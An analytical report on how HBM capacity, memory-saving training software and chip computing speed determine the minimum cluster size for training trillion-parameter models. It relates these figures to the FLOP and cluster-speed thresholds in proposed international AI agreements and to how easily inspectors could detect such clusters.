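In 2021, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that it took 64 V100s just to fit the training state of a 100-billion-parameter model. At their 20 bytes per parameter, the state is 2 terabytes, and 64 V100s have 2.05 terabytes of HBM. At 16 bytes per parameter, 50 V100s would be enough. For a 1-trillion-parameter model, they calculated that it would take 800 V100s or 320 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Either cluster has 25.6 terabytes of HBM for a 20-terabyte training state, so the usable share is 78%, close to the 80% rule.

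Kimi K2 is a better test because its developers describe a layout they actually used. They trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, also with 80 gigabytes of HBM. One copy of the model occupies 256 chips, in 16 pipeline stages with the experts divided among 16 chips in each. The formula gives 208 chips if the training state fills the HBM and 298 if it fills 70%. The actual number falls between these, so the formula looks about right.

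However, the agreement is partly a coincidence. The 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients take up about 6 terabytes, or 24 gigabytes per chip. Everything the team counts as training state comes to about 30 gigabytes per chip, or 38% of its HBM, which is little more than half the share assumed in the table. The rest of the HBM was for activations, and not all of them fit. In a cluster of only 256 chips, the team could move some of the optimiser values to the servers' ordinary memory. If all 16 bytes per parameter had to fit into 30 gigabytes per chip, the model would need about 555 chips, close to the 512 in the Korthikanti team's test.

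Moonshot also considered DualPipe, a pipeline schedule from DeepSeek that reduces idle time but doubles the memory for weights and gradients. It rejected DualPipe because it would have had to split the model further to fit the extra memory. Moonshot kept the K2 layout for the next version of the model, according to *Kimi K2.5*.

Two South Korean models give a rough idea of how developers use more HBM. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a layout for H200s with 16 pipeline stages and the experts divided among eight chips, which makes 128 chips per copy. For the next model, the developers moved to B200s and needed only eight stages, or 64 chips per copy. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the change to the B200's larger memory. But a B200 has at most about 1.4 times the memory of an H200, so memory alone probably does not explain the halving. The models also differ,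 and the newer one recomputes all the activations within each layer, which saves memory.

The A.X developers wanted fewer stages because chips in a shorter pipeline spend less time idle, and they used the remaining chips for more copies of the model. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an unrelated model trained on H200s, recommends dropping pipeline parallelism when memory is sufficient and the batch is small, because training then runs faster. Both teams used the extra memory to train faster on a cluster they already had, but a developer with few chips could use it to fit the same model on a smaller cluster.

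## How far can software reduce the HBM that training needs?

Software can reduce the HBM needed to a small fraction of the training state. Researchers have run training for models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single chip by keeping nearly everything in ordinary server memory or on disks. This slows training, especially for mixture-of-experts models. Smaller optimiser values and lower precision save less, roughly half of the training state, and may make the model worse.

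This section uses the same example, a model with 1 trillion parameters. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, its training state needs at least 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of HBM each, or 56 chips with 288 gigabytes each.

### Recomputing activations

A chip can keep only the input to each layer instead of storing every activation until the backward pass. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer's forward pass again to recompute the other activations.

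For GPT-3, one sequence of 2,048 tokens produces 2.87 gigabytes of activations per layer, or about 275 gigabytes in all. The input to a layer is much smaller:

2,048 tokens × 12,288 values × 2 bytes = 50 million bytes, or 0.05 gigabytes

The inputs to all 96 layers take up 4.8 gigabytes, and the layer that the chip is currently recomputing needs another 2.9 gigabytes. The total is about 8 gigabytes, a reduction of 97%.

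Recomputing activations adds about a third to the arithmetic of training, because it requires a second forward pass. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and the backward pass about 4. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, quote the rule of thumb that 30% more computation saves over 80% of the activation memory.

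Recomputation leaves the training state at 16 bytes per parameter, so the bare minimum for the example is still 200 or 56 chips. But it brings a real cluster closer to that minimum, because activations take up less of each chip's HBM.

Recomputing attention results takes a lot of time for very long texts, because the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, while the size of the results grows only in proportion to the length. *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 35-billion-parameter model on sequences of about half a million tokens. A training step took 260 seconds when the attention results were recomputed and 200 seconds when they were kept in server memory. At 32,000 tokens, however, keeping the results made training 9% slower than recomputing them.

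### Smaller optimiser values

Adam's two running averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes, which makes them the obvious place to save. There are several ways to shrink them:

- Muon's single average per weight brings the total down to 12 bytes.
- 8-bit Adam keeps both averages but stores each in one byte. The chip converts them to a more precise format for the update and then rounds them again. The total is 10 bytes.
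- Low-rank methods compress the gradient of each table of weights into a smaller table and keep averages only for that. If a table has 8,192 rows and the compressed version has 1,024, the averages and the table needed for the compression take up about 1.5 bytes per weight. The total is 9.5 bytes.

The evidence at this scale is strongest for Muon, because Moonshot and DeepSeek both used it to train models with more than 1 trillion parameters. However, its training state is harder to divide among chips.

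LoRA, a related technique, saves far more memory by leaving the original weights fixed and training only small tables added to them. The fixed weights take 2 bytes each, so the example model would fit on about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus a little for the added tables. But LoRA is a method of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so someone has to train that model first. Yang and Wen also note that, on demanding specialised tasks, LoRA does worse than training all the weights.

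### Weights and gradients in 8 or 4 bits

Storing the working weights and gradients in 8 bits saves only 2 of the 16 bytes, and storing them in 4 bits saves 3. Neither change affects the other 12 bytes, which hold the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages. The table gives the minimum for the example if the training state could fill all of the HBM.

| Change to the standard set-up | Bytes per parameter | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
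|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 200 | 56 |
| 8-bit weights and gradients | 14 | 175 | 49 |
| 4-bit weights and gradients | 13 | 163 | 46 |
| Muon | 12 | 150 | 42 |
| No 32-bit copy of the weights | 12 | 150 | 42 |
| 8-bit Adam | 10 | 125 | 35 |
| Low-rank averages | 9.5 | 119 | 33 |
| 8-bit Adam, weights and gradients | 8 | 100 | 28 |

Even in the last row, the number of chips falls only by half. Moving from an 80-gigabyte chip to a 288-gigabyte one reduces the number more than any of these changes does.

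The byte counts are calculations of memory use and don't account for model quality, which these methods could reduce. The main risk is rounding errors, which can build up over a long training run. Yin and Qian (2025), in *GreedySnake*, describe 8-bit arithmetic and 16-bit optimiser values as recent explorations and say that optimisers still typically use 32 bits.

Dropping the 32-bit copy of the weights risks losing small updates to rounding. Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, count only 12 bytes per parameter because their system updates 16-bit weights directly. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on maths problems, and the accuracy matched that of other training systems (for the smaller model, 88.99% compared with 88.91% for ordinary training). This result may not hold for training from scratch, which takes many more steps over which small errors can add up.

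### How offloading works

Offloading leaves the training state at its full size but keeps most of it outside the HBM. In its most complete form, a training step goes like this:

1. The server sends the 16-bit weights of one layer to the chip. While the chip runs the forward pass for that layer, the next layer's weights are already on their way.
2. The chip deletes each layer's weights after use and keeps only some of the layers' inputs.
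3. In the backward pass, the server sends the weights again, starting from the last layers. The chip recomputes the activations, calculates the gradients and sends them back.
4. The server's own processor updates the weights. Adam's averages never leave the server.

Ordinary processors are far slower than AI chips, but they can manage the last step, the update. *ZeRO-Offload* explains that the arithmetic in the update grows only with the size of the model, while the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes also grows with the size of the batch.

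Developers can also offload only part of the state. If the 16-bit weights stay in HBM and everything else moves to the server, the chips hold 2 bytes per parameter. The example would then need 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of HBM each, or 7 chips with 288 gigabytes each. If the weights also move to the server, one chip is enough, as long as its HBM can hold the piece of the model it is working on.

### When the chip has to wait

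The connection between the server and the chip is much slower than HBM. A layer with P parameters has 2P bytes of 16-bit weights, and its forward pass takes 2P FLOP for each token. If the connection carries B bytes per second, the chip performs F FLOP per second, and the batch has T tokens, then:

transfer time = 2P / B

computing time = 2P × T / F

The transfer adds no time when the computing takes at least as long, which requires T to be at least F / B. The size of the layer cancels out, so a bigger model of the same kind doesn't need a bigger batch.

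A mixture-of-experts model needs more tokens because the server has to send every expert. The example model has about 31 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, so it needs about 31 times as many tokens.

The next table applies this to a chip running at 40% utilisation and as fast as an H100, which can perform up to about 990 trillion FLOP per second. The bandwidths come from *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). PCIe is the standard connection inside servers, and NVLink-C2C is a faster one that joins the AI chip to the server processor in Nvidia's GH200 module.

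| Connection | Gigabytes per second, one way | Tokens to hide the weights, ordinary model | Tokens to hide the weights, example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4 | 32 | 12,400 | 386,000 |
| PCIe 5 | 64 | 6,200 | 193,000 |
| NVLink-C2C | 450 | 900 | 27,500 |
| Fast disk | about 10 | 39,600 | 1.2 million |

For comparison, the HBM of an H200 delivers 4,800 gigabytes per second, 75 times as much as PCIe 5.

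These batches are large but realistic. Kimi K2's had 67 million tokens, though the team spread them over many chips. A single chip would have to process such a batch in small pieces, and in the usual schedule it would reload all the weights for every piece. Yin and Qian's system instead runs every piece through one layer before starting the next, so it transfers the weights only twice per step.

Storing the optimiser values on disk adds another delay, because the server must read and rewrite all of them in every step. In the example, the server reads 12 terabytes and writes 12 terabytes, which takes 40 minutes in total at 10 gigabytes per second. One H100 would need a batch of about 5 million tokens to stay busy for that long.

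Yin and Qian found the same effect in practice. With a 65-billion-parameter model, each extra piece of the batch added 16.4 seconds of computing and only 1.1 seconds of disk traffic, so with enough pieces the whole update could run during the computing and add no time. Their system eventually reached a similar top speed even when all the training data it could offload was on disk.

The server's processor can be a tighter limit than the connection. Yang and Wen timed the backward pass of a 14-billion-parameter model on an A100. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the chip took 225 milliseconds for the stage they measured. Sending the gradients to the server took 24 milliseconds, and updating the weights took 152. Both were hidden behind the chip's computation, and the A100 was busy 97% of the time. At that rate, 4 sequences would have been enough to hide the transfer, but hiding the update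 as well would have required about 25.

### From 13 billion to 175 billion parameters on one chip

In 2021, ZeRO-Offload trained a model with 13 billion parameters on one V100. It kept the 16-bit weights on the chip, where they took up 26 of its 32 gigabytes, and moved the gradients and optimiser values to the server's memory. The chip ran at 40 trillion FLOP per second on a 10-billion-parameter model, compared with 30 trillion without offloading on a model small enough to fit on the chip.

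ZeRO-Infinity, which followed in the same year, could also move the weights out of HBM, and could use disks as well as server memory. HBM therefore no longer had to hold the 2 bytes per parameter that had limited its predecessor. Later systems mostly reduce the time that chips spend waiting for data to be transferred.

For several tests, the table compares the number of chips used with the number that would be needed to hold the whole training state in HBM at 16 bytes per parameter.

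| System | Year | Parameters (billions) | Chips used | Chips needed to hold the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | 2021 | 13 | 1 V100 (32 GB) | 7 |
| GreedySnake | 2025 | 175 | 1 A100 (40 GB) | 70 |
| Horizon-LM | 2026 | 120 | 1 H200 (141 GB) | 14 |
| SlideFormer (Yang and Wen) | 2026 | 123 | 1 RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 82 |
| OOM | 2026 | 122 | 4 H100s (80 GB) | 25 |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for games, and it has no HBM at all.

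Horizon-LM, from February 2026, keeps the model in server memory and uses HBM only as a temporary workspace. The chip has two buffers for weights, so one can fill while the chip computes from the other. Yuan and colleagues tested the design by adding layers to a model, growing it from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters. The HBM set aside for the layers stayed at 3.8 gigabytes, and the speed fell by only 20%. But wider layers need more HBM, because the chip has to hold each layer while computing with it.

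Server memory then becomes the limit. Horizon-LM's largest model has 120 billion parameters, which at 12 bytes each took up 1.44 of the server's 1.5 terabytes. With a 32-bit copy of the weights, the model would not have fitted.

On an A100, Horizon-LM ran at 128 trillion FLOP per second (41% of the chip's peak) with a 7-billion-parameter model and 114 trillion (37%) with a 32-billion-parameter model. On the faster GH200, the same models ran at 284 trillion and just over 250 trillion, which is 25–30% of that chip's peak. MegaTrain, which the same group published in April, has the same largest model and almost the same design. In its tests, training was 31% slower without the second buffer.

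Researchers disagree about how much offloading slows training. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes the chips in existing systems as severely under-used, and proposes letting the chip read some weights directly from server memory. Yang and Wen report 90 to 95% of the speed of training without offloading. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. With large batches, GreedySnake reached 128 trillion FLOP per second per chip with a 175-billion-parameter model on four A100s, about 41% of the A100's peak.

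Mixture-of-experts models train less efficiently on these systems. OOM, the newest of them (November 2026), trained a model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, at 10,900 tokens per second on four H100s. That is about 17% of the chips' peak, less than half of the 40% assumed in the table of connections. The run also used about 1.7 terabytes of server memory, and three other systems, including MegaTrain, ran out of memory on the same machine.

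None of these tests was a complete training run of a large model from scratch. But offloading mostly changes where the numbers are stored and leaves the arithmetic the same, so there is little reason to expect a worse model. In runs of up to 500 steps, the error of models trained with OOM stayed within 0.11% of the error of models trained with a standard system.

### HBM capacity and speed

In principle, a single chip could train a trillion-parameter model by keeping the training state on disks, so training has no fixed minimum number of chips. However, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 240 years at 40% utilisation.

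The chip would still need some HBM as a workspace. If the example model had 60 equal layers, each layer's 16-bit weights would take up 33 gigabytes. Two layer-sized buffers for weights and one for gradients would need about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a 288-gigabyte chip. On an 80-gigabyte chip, the software would have to load each layer's experts in groups.

More HBM than that makes training faster. Yang and colleagues measured this on four H100s with the 35-billion-parameter model. When they streamed all the experts from server memory, each chip used 11 gibibytes of HBM (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte) and a step took 8.5 seconds. Keeping some of the experts' training state on the chips raised HBM use to 65 gibibytes per chip and cut the step time to 5 seconds.

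An inspector therefore couldn't treat 200 chips, or 56, as the smallest cluster worth looking for. A developer with fewer chips could still train the model, but would have to use offloading or the other methods and accept their drawbacks.

### Server memory is scarce too

Offloading replaces HBM with ordinary DRAM, which is also in short supply. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current kind of server memory, cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. At those prices, enough chips to hold the example's 16 terabytes would have cost about $70,000 in 2025 and $384,000 a year later.

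The shortage will probably continue. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. Data-centre SSDs are not an easy alternative, because they were also in short supply by July, according to *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026). Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend* relays a forecast that the price of the flash memory in SSDs will rise by another 15 to 20% in the last quarter of 2026.

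This makes offloading more expensive, but it would hardly stop a government. At 2025 prices, 200 H100s would cost about $6 million, many times the price of the DRAM that could replace their memory. TechRadar's figures for revenue and average price imply that the industry sold about 13 billion gigabytes of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, and the example needs only roughly a millionth of that.

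## Does memory or computing speed decide how many chips a training run needs?

Computing speed decides the number of chips for nearly every large model trained from scratch. Training the 1-trillion-parameter example in 100 days takes about 880 H100s, although 200 have enough memory to hold it. Memory decides the number when a run involves little arithmetic for the size of the model, as in a short period of further training for an existing large model.

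### The compute minimum

A developer with a deadline needs enough chips to finish the arithmetic in time:

chips = total FLOP / (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves during training, and the calculations here assume 40%. At about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, training the example on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so:

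3 × 10²⁴ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) = 877 chips

The cluster also has to hold the model in memory, so the number of chips a run needs is the larger of the compute minimum and the memory minimum. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates it the same way.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips to finish in 100 days | Chips to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
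| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2,780 | 200 |
| H100 | 990 | 880 | 200 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 390 | 84 |

The number of chips needed for a 100-day run tracks computing speed rather than memory. It falls by a factor of 7.2 from the A100 to the B200, exactly the increase in speed, while memory per chip grows only 2.4-fold. The H100 has no more memory than the second A100 but still cuts the number from 2,780 to 880.

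Xu and colleagues applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. They assumed 15.6 trillion tokens, 40% utilisation and a deadline of 60 days. They found that the run would need 18,478 H100s to meet the deadline but only 102 to have enough memory, with 80% of the HBM usable. Meta reported using more than 16,000. Because the 60-day deadline is an assumption, the match only shows that the formula gives the right order of magnitude, which is all Xu and colleagues claim.

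In practice, memory mostly determines how many chips each copy of the model occupies, and the deadline determines how many copies work in parallel. In Meta's layout, one copy occupied 128 chips, a little above the memory minimum. Reaching 18,478 chips would take 145 such copies, or 18,560 chips after rounding up to whole copies.

GPT-4 was probably also trained on far more chips than it needed for memory. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025), a study from Intel and Georgia Tech, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days for the training run, but only 461 A100s to hold the training state at 20 bytes per parameter. The figure of 461 depends on an outside estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

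A longer deadline reduces the compute minimum in proportion. The example run would take one H100 240 years, so 2,900 chips could finish it in a month, or 240 chips in a year. Lower precision also reduces the compute minimum. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so at the same utilisation 440 chips would finish in 100 days. Lower precision reduces the memory minimum less, from 200 chips to 175.

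### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The gap between the two minimums is much wider for a larger run. Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters and takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These assumed numbers represent a run over a hundred times larger than the example.

| Chip | Chips to finish in 100 days | Chips to hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 146,000 | 600 |
| B200 | 64,300 | 250 |

This model needs 167 times as much computation as the example, but its training state is only three times as large. Six hundred H100s could hold this model, but they would take 67 years to train it. Doubling the HBM on each chip would halve the number of chips needed to hold the model, but finishing the training on schedule would still take 146,000 chips unless the extra memory also raised utilisation.

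### How long training takes at the memory minimum

A developer with just enough chips to hold a model can still train it, given enough time. The time follows from putting the memory minimum into the compute formula:

seconds = (total FLOP / (training state × utilisation)) × (HBM per chip / peak FLOP/s per chip)

The first part depends on the model and the second on the chip. Training takes longer on chips with more memory relative to their speed, because fewer chips are needed to hold the model and together they do less arithmetic per second.

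The table gives this ratio of memory to speed, in gigabytes per quadrillion FLOP/s, and what the ratio means for the example. The speeds of the newer chips come from Xu and colleagues. The B300 is assumed to have the same 16-bit speed as the B200. The MI300X and MI355X are AMD chips.

| Chip | HBM (GB) | GB per quadrillion FLOP/s | Chips to hold the model | Days to train it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
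| A100, first version | 40 | 128 | 400 | 700 |
| A100, second version | 80 | 256 | 200 | 1,390 |
| H100 | 80 | 81 | 200 | 440 |
| H200 | 141 | 142 | 114 | 770 |
| B200 | 192 | 85 | 84 | 460 |
| B300 | 288 | 128 | 56 | 690 |
| MI300X | 192 | 147 | 84 | 790 |
| MI355X | 288 | 114 | 56 | 620 |

These times assume that the training state fills all of the HBM, which leaves no room for activations. If the training state filled 70% of the HBM, the example would need 286 H100s and take about 306 days.

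Training on 84 B200s instead of 200 H100s would need far fewer packages and take about as long, because the B200s have nearly as much total computing speed, 191 H100-equivalents. The 56 B300s have 127, and the 200 older A100s have only 63. So the growth of HBM since 2020 has greatly reduced the number of packages needed to hold a model, but the smallest cluster that can hold one has no less computing speed than it did with the A100.

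Versions with less memory have a lower ratio of memory to computing speed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing, gives 180 gigabytes as the lower figure for the B200. That is 80 gigabytes per quadrillion FLOP/s, almost the same as the H100's ratio.

Over a longer period, computing speed has clearly grown faster than memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. It finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If both trends continued, memory per FLOP/s would halve about every two and a half years.

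That forecast looks doubtful, because the ratio has had no steady trend since 2020. It fell by two-thirds from the second A100 to the H100, rose with the H200, fell again with the B200 and rose with the B300. Rubin has the same capacity as the B300 and computes faster, so its ratio must be lower. The long trend also includes large one-off gains from hardware that Nvidia added for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and from specialised units for multiplying tables of numbers that it added in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that some other studies, which treat the specialised units differently and cover more kinds of chip, find 16-bit growth rates 26 to 37 percentage points lower.

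The formula also shows why memory matters more for mixture-of-experts models. Both the arithmetic and the training state are proportional to the total number of parameters, so training time at the memory minimum depends on the number of tokens and the share of parameters that each token uses, not on the model's size. The example model uses 3.2% of its parameters per token and takes 440 days at the H100 memory minimum. Llama 3.1 was trained on the same amount of text but uses all its parameters for each token, so it would take about 37 years at its own minimum of 81 H100s. A developer could plausibly train a sparse model near the memory minimum, but this would be impractical for a large model that uses all its parameters.

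### When memory sets the number

The two minimums are equal when the chips that hold a model need exactly the available time to train it. For the example on H100s with a 100-day deadline, the crossover is at:

200 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Above about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, the deadline decides the number of chips, and below it memory does. The crossover moves with the deadline. It is about 7 × 10²² FLOP for 10 days and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for a year, so a patient developer is more likely to run into the memory limit. (With 8-bit arithmetic, the 100-day crossover rises to about 1.2 × 10²⁴.)

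Few developers would train this model from scratch with so little computation. At the 100-day crossover, it would train on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. A developer with a small budget would normally choose a smaller model, which also needs less memory. For an ordinary model of any size, the crossover on H100s is at 114 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Llama 3.1 trained on. Memory therefore rarely sets the number of chips for training from scratch, except when a very sparse model has a long deadline.

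Memory can decide the number of chips for further training, because someone else has already done most of the arithmetic. Suppose a developer takes the finished example model and trains it with another 10²² FLOP, or about 52 billion tokens, in 10 days. Finishing on time takes only 30 H100s, but holding the training state takes 200, which would finish the work in a day and a half. With B200s, the time limit requires 13 chips and the training state requires 84. With B300s, the numbers are 13 and 56. More HBM per chip therefore directly reduces the size of the cluster.

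These figures don't account for software that saves memory. If only the 16-bit weights stay in HBM, 25 H100s can hold the model, and training time again sets the minimum, at 30. Reinforcement learning, a common form of further training, also requires the model to generate large amounts of text, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

Further training matters for an agreement because it could start from models that are already public. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so nobody can recall those models. The draft agreement therefore has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, and counts any training of a pre-agreement model as further training. In the example, 200 H100s would reach that limit in about 15 days. Anyone willing to take longer could use less computing speed,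 but would then have to find a way around the memory minimum.

### A simulation of chips with more HBM

More HBM can also make a cluster faster, because the developer can split the model into fewer pieces. The formulas above leave out this effect because they use the same utilisation for every chip.

Tithi and colleagues simulated the effect of HBM capacity on training speed in June 2025. They took an existing program that calculates how long each part of a training step should take, and extended it to mixture-of-experts models. They report that its estimates were within about 10% of measurements from real training on 64 H100s. They then modelled a cluster of 512 chips and varied the HBM on each from 80 to 1,280 gigabytes. For each memory size, the program searched the possible ways of dividing the model among the chips and kept the fastest.

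The first test used a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, meant to resemble GPT-4. Speed rose most between 80 and 320 gigabytes of memory per chip and then levelled off. At 80 gigabytes, the best layout divided each layer among 16 chips, and exchanging data took 79% of the running time, compared with 1.6% at 640 gigabytes. With enough memory, the chips could also stop recomputing activations.

Over the whole range, the speed rose by a factor of 3.75 on a very fast optical network that doesn't exist yet. The study also gives a factor of 4.9, probably for a more conventional network, where the exchanges take longer.

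A much larger model, with 29 trillion parameters, needed at least 320 gigabytes per chip to run at all. It kept getting faster up to about 1.28 terabytes, although the gains were gradual. (At 320 gigabytes, the 512 chips have only 5.6 bytes of HBM per parameter. The simulated software must have kept some of the training state elsewhere, which the program allowed.)

The plateau at 320 gigabytes is specific to this cluster and model, not a general limit on useful memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 1.8-trillion-parameter model has a training state of 29 terabytes, which would fill 70% of the cluster's HBM at 80 gigabytes per chip but only 18% at 320. The large gains therefore came when the cluster was close to the minimum memory needed to train the model. The 880 H100s that could train the example model in 100 days have 70 terabytes of HBM for a 16-terabyte training state, so they would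 probably gain less from extra memory.

The simulated chips also differ from those in the tables above. They run at 4.6 quadrillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, more than four times as fast as the H100, and do most of their arithmetic in 8 bits. Faster chips spend a larger share of their time on exchanges, so they benefit more from reducing them. The training sequences were also long, at 32,768 tokens, which increases the memory needed for activations. Chips as slow as today's, training on shorter texts, would probably benefit less from the same memory.

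Another test weakens the idea that computing speed alone decides the number of chips. Tithi and colleagues made the chips in an 8,192-chip cluster eight times faster and changed nothing else. The 1.8-trillion-parameter model trained only 1.4 to 1.7 times faster, depending on the network, so utilisation must have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level. The compute minimum is therefore a fair estimate only as long as memory and networks improve along with the logic dies. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that HBM bandwidth grew about fourfold from the A100 to the B200, while 16-bit speed grew sevenfold. Newer chips may therefore find 40% utilisation harder to reach.

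### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that set thresholds are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Limit on cluster speed |
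|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | none given |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |

The limit in the strictest prohibition is a thousand times lower than in the loosest. The next table shows roughly how many H100s it takes to reach each limit if time is the only constraint.

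| Training FLOP | H100s for 100 days | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 30 | 8 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 80,000 |

HBM matters most for a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator who wanted to train the example model to that level in a year would need 80 H100s to finish in time, but 200 to have enough memory. At 10²⁵ FLOP, finishing in a year would already take 800. At 10²⁷ FLOP, no plausible change in HBM per chip would affect the number of chips needed, except through its effect on utilisation.

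The limits on computing speed are a second barrier. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, would take roughly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, would take about 290 days.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the same chips would take 18 days and five years respectively. Scher and colleagues consider 10²² FLOP easy to reach with undeclared chips and 10²⁴ FLOP somewhat impractical.

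On their assumptions, the same cluster would reach their lower limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days. An owner could therefore break that rule with too few chips to require monitoring. Memory would still limit which models the owner could train. Sixteen H100s can hold the training state of a model with up to 80 billion parameters, so the owner could not train the largest public models without offloading or similar methods.

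Scher and colleagues argue that HBM matters for training, but less than the number of operations per second. The numbers support this for training from scratch, but the argument is less convincing for further training. Under the draft's definition, an owner could keep 7 B200s with 1.3 terabytes of HBM, or 50 A100s with 4 terabytes. The A100s could hold a model of 250 billion parameters, three times as many as the permitted H100s could hold. Scher and colleagues expect that their limit may have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents, which would halve all of these capacities.

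### Cluster sizes that inspectors can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes much weaker below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, where a site draws 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues similarly think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably relatively easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

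The example falls far below that level whether memory or time sets the number of chips. A cluster of 880 H100s would draw roughly 0.9 megawatts, and a cluster of 200 would draw roughly 0.2 megawatts. Replacing the 880 H100s with 390 B200s still leaves 880 H100-equivalents, because the amount of arithmetic and the deadline are the same. Such a run would have been hard to find even with the chips of 2022, so growth in HBM can't be the cause.

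A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need 146,000 H100-equivalents, well above the level. But a cluster of 10,000 could do the same work in four years, or reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Detecting large sites could therefore support a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP for some years, but not, on its own, a ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

The number of sites to check rises quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Aircraft can photograph small sites more sharply than satellites can, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

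Sales records can also help estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a million H100s could do more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, above every threshold in the table.

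The level of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single study and on the assumption that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The conversion from megawatts to H100-equivalents will change as well, because it is based on how much power H100 servers use. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power consumption of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 15 years, far more slowly than their speed. A site with newer chips could therefore have more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and still draw less than 10 megawatts.

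## What does faster memory change?

Faster memory speeds up text generation much more than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text. It still matters for training, because reinforcement learning involves generating large amounts of text. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, and in published tests it generated text 1.06 to 3.5 times as fast.

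### The roofline model

A chip can calculate while it reads the next data from HBM, so the time a calculation takes depends on the slower of the two:

time = the larger of (FLOP / peak FLOP/s) and (bytes read / bandwidth)

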